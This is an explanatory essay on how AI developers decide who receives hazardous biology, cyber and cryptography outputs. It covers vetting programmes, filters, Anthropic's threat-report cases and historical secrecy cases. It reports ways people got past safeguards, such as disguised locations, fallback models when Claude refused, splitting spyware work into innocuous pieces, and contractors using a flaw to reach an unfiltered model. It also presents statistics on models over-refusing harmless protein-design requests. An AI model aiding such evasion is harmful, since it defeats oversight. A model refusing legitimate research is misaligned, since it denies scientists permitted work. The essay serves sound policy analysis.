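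The reports are at least as frequent as METR's proposed trials, but open-weight models can spread an ability faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model, Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.1, after 64 days. Anthropic's rule for extra analyses doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the company's own models. The ICO's advice on anonymised data is broader, since it calls for a new assessment when somebody else releases data that make identification easier.

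A new report can also depend on old evidence. If Anthropic published one in December 2026, it could describe models released a few weeks earlier. But unless the company had run its own laboratory trial, its best evidence about novices doing practical work might still come from people who used mid-2025 models.

METR therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. It estimates that recent filters for questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a published trial like Active Site's would start that work about six months after the last participant left the laboratory.

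## Can a developer know who is receiving an output?

A company can decide whether to release a model without knowing who its users are. It can assume that some will be malicious and assess the model against the hypothetical attackers in its safety policy. Applying the same standard to each answer is harder, because the company then has to know who is asking and judge whether that particular person is a threat.

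A developer would find it difficult to know who is receiving an output, even with a very good test, because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a million people ask a model advanced questions about biology, and 100 of them want to cause harm. The company's test flags 99% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so only about 1% of the people flagged are attackers. To decide about the release, the company needed only a rough idea of how many attackers there were and what they could do.

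### How developers sort their users

The simplest check is to verify who the customer is. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to build software on some of its most advanced models. Somebody had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned user to come back under a new name, but it doesn't reveal what anyone wants the model for.

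When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it set up a trusted-access programme that offered a less restricted version to life-science institutions after vetting their legitimacy, their planned use of the model, and their biosafety and security. In February 2026 it added a cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so OpenAI uses facts about the person to decide how much help to give.

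Anthropic has released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying parameters (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Mythos 5 went first to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 is for the public and has additional filters that react to topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter reacts in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Anthropic favoured broad coverage over precision in these filters so that it could launch sooner. As a result, some people with harmless questions also get the weaker model.

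Anthropic can also exempt approved users from its filters for chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it was introducing a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology. Two people can therefore get answers of different quality to the same question because Anthropic trusts one of them more.

These programmes sort people by trust, whereas the companies' thresholds mostly describe ability. For known weapons the two fit together fairly well, because the main worry is beginners and an established laboratory has less to gain. For new weapons they conflict, because the feared attacker is a well-resourced team of scientists with exactly the qualifications that a vetting programme looks for. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemistry, people with more expertise got more out of the model. A vetted expert may therefore be among the people the model helps most,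 and the company has to rely on its judgement of that person's intentions and employer.

Qualifications aren't a dependable guide to ability either. Anthropic asked six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist produced better plans than any of the three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Six pairs are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a person without the right specialism may still be able to use a specialist answer.

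### Biologists with an unknown purpose

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported either biological weapons or ordinary medicine. The company banned the accounts it identified, but it doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

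| Subject of the work | Why it worried Anthropic | Possible peaceful use | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily | A military institute would do the research | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the original requests |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | The work could produce a pandemic strain | Recognising dangerous natural strains early | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
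| How a family of viruses evades immunity | The findings could also help to strengthen a virus | Weakening a virus | Let a model draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom toxins | Some related toxins are under export control | Painkillers and antidepressants | Mostly allowed the work |
| Redesign of several toxins | The user wanted their identities kept vague in reports | New medicines | Mostly allowed the work |

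The filters did best in the first two cases, where they could react to the subject without information about the user. They mostly allowed the work on toxins because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that no filter can preserve the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because a filter can't reliably identify an expert's intent. It now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities in biology.

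Outside experts could not determine what the scientists wanted either. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see a researcher's publications, their institution's funding and affiliations, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. A military employer isn't enough to show a connection, since the US armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops.

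All five cases involved people who got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, often by disguising their location. The ban makes this concealment a weaker sign of bad intent, because a scientist with an entirely peaceful project in one of those countries also has to hide their location to use Claude. Another expert told Gounder that the people involved could have been legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as colleagues elsewhere. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

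Users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have honestly given the wrong answer if an interviewer had asked what their work was for.

A trusted-user programme can ask for the kinds of evidence that Koblentz lists, which a filter does not receive. It would probably have turned away the anonymous account with a randomly generated email address in the third case. The first case would be harder, because somebody would have to decide whether a military institute in a rival country deserves trust.

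### When the account belongs to somebody else

Vetting an account holder helps only if that person is the one who reads the answers. The account used to draft the grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the first case, a platform served dozens of researchers through a service that didn't retain their conversations. The platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer when Claude would refuse. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days.

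Some recipients don't know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic's models over ten days and showed the customers the replies. Anthropic could not have learned anything about those customers by checking the account holder.

Criminals also use other people's accounts. In one series of attacks, members of an extortion group stole an organisation's key for using AI models, and an attacker used it for about three weeks. To the AI company, the requests would have appeared to come from a paying customer. One attacker in the same group of cases also claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies for reporting security flaws, and to have broken into those same companies. Judged only on that record of legitimate reports, the attacker would have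 looked like a good candidate for a cybersecurity programme.

Investigators used to take a long campaign against many victims as a sign of a government or a large criminal group, since few others had enough skilled people. Anthropic now says sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In its cases, a political activist with stolen keys, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator all ran such campaigns. Anthropic's separate analysis of 832 cases of malicious use also found that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers had become less effective.

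Anthropic detected these cases and selected the ones in the threat report as the most notable, so they can't show how common such attackers are. They also don't show that attackers have become impossible to identify. Anthropic linked one campaign to Russian espionage from the operators' methods, their targets and a nickname one of them used, but only after watching them work, by which time they had already received a great deal of help. An investigation can justify banning somebody, but it comes too late for a decision about their first request.

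Recipients are even harder to identify when a developer looks at requests one at a time. An Iranian user building spyware split the project into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work was spread over later, smaller sessions. To recognise such a project, a developer has to keep records and connect them, but some customers pay for services that keep none.

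### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

Developers also have to distinguish among their own workers. AI companies hire contractors to rate a model's answers and to test it, including by "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms these contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models.

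The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. In effect, Anthropic treated everyone on the platforms as a trusted recipient because of how their messages arrived. Outside firms had vetted the contractors they supplied, but Anthropic said many of these firms couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training. It thought such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

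After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk.

| Source of the marked conversations | Number | Conversations that staff then read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

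The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either good or harmful ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, since a complete novice would probably need help over a long project. But the search was weakest for red-teamers, among whom an attacker would have been hardest to notice because their job is to write dangerous requests. If five of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three, and a reader might not have recognised one that was in the sample.

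Anthropic concluded more broadly that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. It also corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked the contractors' platforms, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if somebody told him they had got round the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than tricked them. Tests of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests don't measure the risk that someone will reach the model without the filter.

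### Two influenza papers

Scientists tried to give dangerous information only to selected people before AI companies faced the problem. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could come to spread through the air between mammals. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish them.

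In December 2011 the board proposed a relative standard. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the work. The government would arrange for people who needed those details, such as public health officials and influenza researchers, to get them privately.

Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified to receive the papers, holding them, and getting laboratories in many countries to keep their contents secret. Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be ready quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board looked at revised versions and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The journals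 published them in May and June.

The lack of a workable system was only part of the reason. The board had also changed its view of the information. It thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that the details could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses. Even so, the case shows that a list of recipients can be hard to keep both useful and secure. The people who could use the details to monitor bird flu worked in many laboratories around the world, and each person added to the list was another who could leak the details.

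### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

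Withholding the details was more practical here because most defenders don't need them. A laboratory looking for dangerous changes in a virus has to know which changes to look for. But a bank can protect itself without learning how the attack works, by moving to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and aren't affected by the weaknesses. The companies still needed to persuade people that the old cryptography was weak, but government agencies could vouch for that after seeing the evidence.

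In Bostrom's terms, the method is a data hazard, and the announcement that a weakness exists is still an idea hazard. Skilled cryptographers elsewhere now know that a search could succeed and that AI models have already succeeded twice. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, so they can't expect to control the discovery for long. The public warning makes sense if defenders can change their systems faster than a rival can repeat the work.

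Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems off the old cryptography several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with the most important systems finishing earlier. The secret method becomes much less useful against an organisation that has changed over. But organisations will change over at different times, so in 2028 the same method could be harmless to Anthropic and ruinous to a hospital that still uses the old cryptography.

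For some secrets, even a prompt change comes too late, because somebody can copy encrypted messages now and read them when an attack becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem, originally for attacks by quantum computers, as a simple inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its data must stay secret, *y* is how long it will take to change its cryptography and *z* is how long it will be before an attacker can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs 5 years to change over. If a rival rediscovers the method in 10 years, then 25 is greater than 10, and the rival can read any records it copied before the change. A company whose messages matter for only a month, and which changes over in six months, is safe from the same rival.

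The value of *z* depends on the recipient and is already zero for anyone who has a workable method, which is a strong reason to keep the list short. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses would let someone read messages or only forge digital signatures, which prove who sent something. If they affect only signatures, old copies matter less, and most of the danger to an organisation ends when it stops accepting the old signatures.

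US officials described the threat differently on the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They would be compatible if the agency was referring to secrets that must be kept for decades and the joint notice to the general public, but the officials didn't offer that explanation.

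## Should some outputs count as hazardous whoever receives them?

A developer that can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker could withhold certain answers from both. Such an absolute limit applies equally to a stranger, a vetted professor and the developer's own contractors. Few people would want one for a drawing of a front-door lock, so the argument is about information that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

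### The case for refusing everyone

Recipients can pass information on. Suppose a company gives a dangerous answer to 200 vetted experts, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 experts, the chance would be only about 18%, but few of the people who need the answer would have it.

Someone who favours judging by recipient can reply that whoever finds the leaked answer still needs the skill and equipment to use it. The company can count those people among the likely recipients without assuming that everyone is dangerous. This reply becomes weaker the longer the leaked text stays useful and online.

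A company's profiles could also describe 99 out of 100 attackers correctly and still fail to prevent a disaster, because the one they miss might succeed. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about a RAND team's analysis, warns that a single pathogen that slips through could cause a global catastrophe.

No useful release is safe against every possible attacker, as Dwork proved for statistics. A developer who insisted on such safety would have to withhold ordinary biology textbooks, so developers have to consider how likely an attack is.

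In an invented example, an answer has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 20 million people, which is an expected loss of 2 lives. If the answer also speeds up work on a vaccine and saves an expected 5 lives, the company should give it. But if the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 20 lives and the company should refuse. Nobody has the evidence to determine which probability is right. People who agree about how bad a pandemic would be can still disagree about whether to give the answer, and supporters of absolute limits see little point in a calculation that depends on a guess.

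A third argument applies more to chatbots than to books. An attacker profile describes what someone can do at the start, but a user can become more capable by asking a model follow-up questions. Brent and McKelvey based their warning about biological weapons on conversations with models, in which a user can ask about each difficulty as it arises. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that, in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading model. A company that classed such a person as a harmless beginner at the first message might therefore be wrong later in the conversation.

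A well-designed trial already allows for this, because it measures what people can do after using the model. The novices in the Active Site trial could question several models for eight weeks, and most still failed at the laboratory work. The argument is therefore much stronger against judging users one answer at a time than against testing a model on a group of novices before release. It is also stronger for written work than for laboratory work, because a novice can copy what the model writes.

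Fixed rules are also easier to apply and harder to argue away. A filter that blocks a subject works without checking whether someone who claims to be a vaccine researcher is telling the truth. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 36 requests about protein design, varying the general instructions that came before each request. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. This is probably because Anthropic's refusals came from a separate filter, since 99.8% of them gave the same reason, while the other models' refusals depended more on the wording.

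A fixed rule could also restrain the company. If it had promised never to give a certain kind of answer, it would find it harder to justify giving one on the grounds that a rival's model already does. Such promises are largely voluntary at present. Gounder points out that Anthropic chose to act in its five biology cases and that no legal safeguards exist.

A precise rule about which outputs are hazardous can miss new dangers. The policy institute CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, argues that "static lists are insufficient" once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers that ability well beyond current AI. A broad rule avoids this gap but also covers a great deal of harmless information.

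### Born secret

Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except data the government has declassified.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a court to stop publication, and Judge Warren blocked it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

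The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that the danger came from bringing together ideas that nobody had published in one place. Warren agreed that the article contained ideas missing from public sources. He added that Morland had needed expertise to recognise which public facts mattered. As an example, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine that millions of people could see but very few could have used that way. An AI model can now do some of this selecting and combining for people who lack the expertise.

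Although the law defines the information by its content, Warren considered who might use it and when. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help "a medium size nation to move faster". Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, so he thought even a delay was valuable. The law also required him to consider consequences, since it forbids disclosure only when the person disclosing the information has reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

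Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause an irreversible nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". Because the comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was, a judge could use it to suppress almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Warren partly met this objection by also considering the benefit of publication, and he saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

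The injunction lasted only a few months. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another newspaper published a separate letter from a member of the public, the government gave up. An appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the article appeared in November 1979.

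Officials had spent months trying to protect information that was already partly public. Warren's ruling on a request to lift the injunction was secret, and the magazine's staff weren't allowed to read it. The lawsuit also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because any foreign weapons programme could infer from it that Morland was largely right. This is good evidence that the rule was hard to enforce against the press, but it doesn't show that publication was harmless, because a country whose scientists had saved a year by reading the article would have had no reason to say so.

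### What refusals cost

The equivalent drawback for AI is a refusal that stops useful work, since the same knowledge often serves both good and harmful ends. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

Weidener and colleagues tried to measure how well models tell the difference. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, with almost the same wording but a protein from a human, from a dangerous microbe, or from an organism or toxin in the highest-risk group. In May 2026, they gave all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, depending on the model.

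Harmless requests made up a third of the total, so Kimi K2.6, at the top of that range, must have refused at least five in six of them. DeepSeek V3.2, at the bottom, refused almost nothing. It refused once in 75 attempts on a separate set of 15 requests that every model ought to refuse, each asked five times.

The researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of highest-risk requests it refused, so that a model couldn't score well just by refusing often. A model that refuses 10% of the harmless requests and 90% of the highest-risk ones scores 0.8, while one that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the highest-risk requests, which suggests it had become stricter mainly about harmless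 ones.

These scores assume that a model should refuse the highest-risk requests in the main test. But the researchers sorted these requests by official lists and deliberately kept a legitimate research purpose in the wording. One example asked for a protein that sticks tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is one way to look for an antidote. A model with a perfect score would refuse people developing such treatments. The test therefore measures how well a model follows an absolute rule based on lists, not whether the rule is good.

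Developers can keep their filters and still catch fewer harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that narrower filters had cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. If Anthropic is right that the newly permitted answers are safe, most of the questions passed on before the change didn't need to be. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the subjects in which its filters caught the fewest harmless questions by mistake, though the ranking doesn't show how many such mistakes remained.

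*Asking open models about molecular biology* criticizes Claude's filters as erratic. In one week, a Claude Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. The paper advises other researchers to keep a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses. In its comparison, every open-weight model answered the question that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused, so a strict filter may send researchers to models whose use the developers can't monitor.

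Refusals do more damage when AI carries out a long series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole project. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of automated protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes better access to tools and knowledge as defenders' only advantage over attackers in biology. A limit that applies to everyone would reduce that advantage. But these studies count refusals without measuring lost vaccines or delayed treatments, and a refusal does little harm if the researcher gets the answer from a colleague ten minutes later.

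### Three physicists without secrets

While the born secret rule was in force, the US government also examined how much its secrecy protected. In 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined later, and one of the first two left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published records of the project, the aim was to learn what a country with limited resources could do.

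The organisers let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody would give away a clue through a facial expression. The physicists expected to finish in a year but took about three. Nobody built the bomb they designed, but Livermore's experts judged the design on paper and concluded that it would have worked, with an explosion roughly the size of the one at Hiroshima.

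This assessment was based on an attacker profile and has the usual weaknesses of one. James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also chose a harder type of design partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers objected that a real government might care more about quick results. The project also assumed that the country already had factories and nuclear material, and the National Security Archive considers access to that material still the biggest barrier.

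The date mattered too. Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb, the three knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read 20 years of published research. The same test would probably have gone differently in 1944, even with equally talented people.

The result suggested that secrecy about design gave less protection than officials might have hoped, but the government didn't relax its rule. The physicists had needed security clearances because their ideas would be secret as soon as they had them. Officials could say publicly only that the three had succeeded using unclassified sources. Other countries can learn even from that statement that the search is worth making. The National Security Archive doesn't fault officials for protecting designs, although nuclear material is the larger obstacle. A design would be most useful to a country that has already obtained the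 material.

### Where the comparison with census data fails

The Nth Country Experiment ended with a judgement on paper because nobody can run a study of dangerous uplift to its harmful end. Researchers instead use harmless materials, stop at one stage or ask experts to mark a plan, and each substitute may be easier or harder than the real task. A company may therefore never learn that its uplift study was wrong about a model. A statistical agency can find such errors in an intruder test of a table, as the Office for National Statistics could by checking its intruders' claims against the original census forms.

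Uncertainty also protects people in a census better than it would protect them from a weapon. The office was satisfied if most of an intruder's claims were wrong, because the intruder usually can't tell which ones are right. But someone in a laboratory can often see that an experiment has failed and try again, so a model that gave wrong answers half the time might only slow them down.

The possible harm differs even more. A disclosure can ruin someone's life, but a data file contains a limited number of people, known to the agency. The agency can reasonably accept a small risk to each of them in exchange for useful statistics. A pandemic would spread to people who had nothing to do with the model or its users. A tiny change in its estimated probability can reverse the decision, as in the example of the 20 million deaths, and there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

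Differential privacy has no obvious equivalent in biology. An agency using it adds random errors to its figures, which protects people whoever the intruder is. This works because researchers want facts about groups, while intruders want facts about individuals. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same fact, and a company that added random errors to the answer would mislead both.

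The comparison overstates the danger from AI in one respect, because an attacker who has learned something from a model still has to obtain materials and do the work, which gives other people time to notice and stop them.

### Combining the two

One compromise is to judge an output by the most capable recipient who could plausibly get it. This suits an open-weight model, because the developer can't choose who downloads it. But the verdict depends on which kind of risk the developer measures. In the lock example, the locksmith is the most capable person but gains only 2 successes in 100, while the burglar gains 40. A developer who looked only at the locksmith's gain would publish the drawing. A cautious developer needs to look for the plausible recipient to whom the output adds the most danger.

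ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design* summarises a tool proposed by RAND researchers. The tool separately scores how severe a change to a virus could be and how capable someone would have to be to make it. The researchers suggest using the scores to set regulatory red lines. Such a line would apply to everyone, but which changes crossed it would depend partly on how much skill they required. If AI made a severe change easy enough for a student, regulators would have to reclassify that change as over the line, even if nobody had learned anything new about the virus.

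A strict system can also give some recipients more access than others. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report, told Axios that governments should fund large new collections of biological data but reserve the most dangerous parts for legitimate scientists. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public data could slow science. Guerra's proposal would limit any slowdown, but somebody would still have to judge each applicant's intentions, which outside experts couldn't do in Anthropic's five cases.

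The same report matches nine defences to six kinds of attacker and considers only disasters at least about ten times as large as COVID-19, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Lone attackers with little training are hard to deter, but cutting off information and materials may stop them. A state can usually get both for itself, so other countries mostly have to deter it by making an attack seem futile or not worth the consequences.

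On this view, the main reason to withhold an answer from everyone is to keep it from lone attackers and small groups. The justification for a rule that ignores who is asking would therefore still depend on who receives the answer. The rule would also work only while those people couldn't get the answer elsewhere. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, at least in general ability, whereas the RAND team expects the hardest of its nine defences to take more than four years to build.
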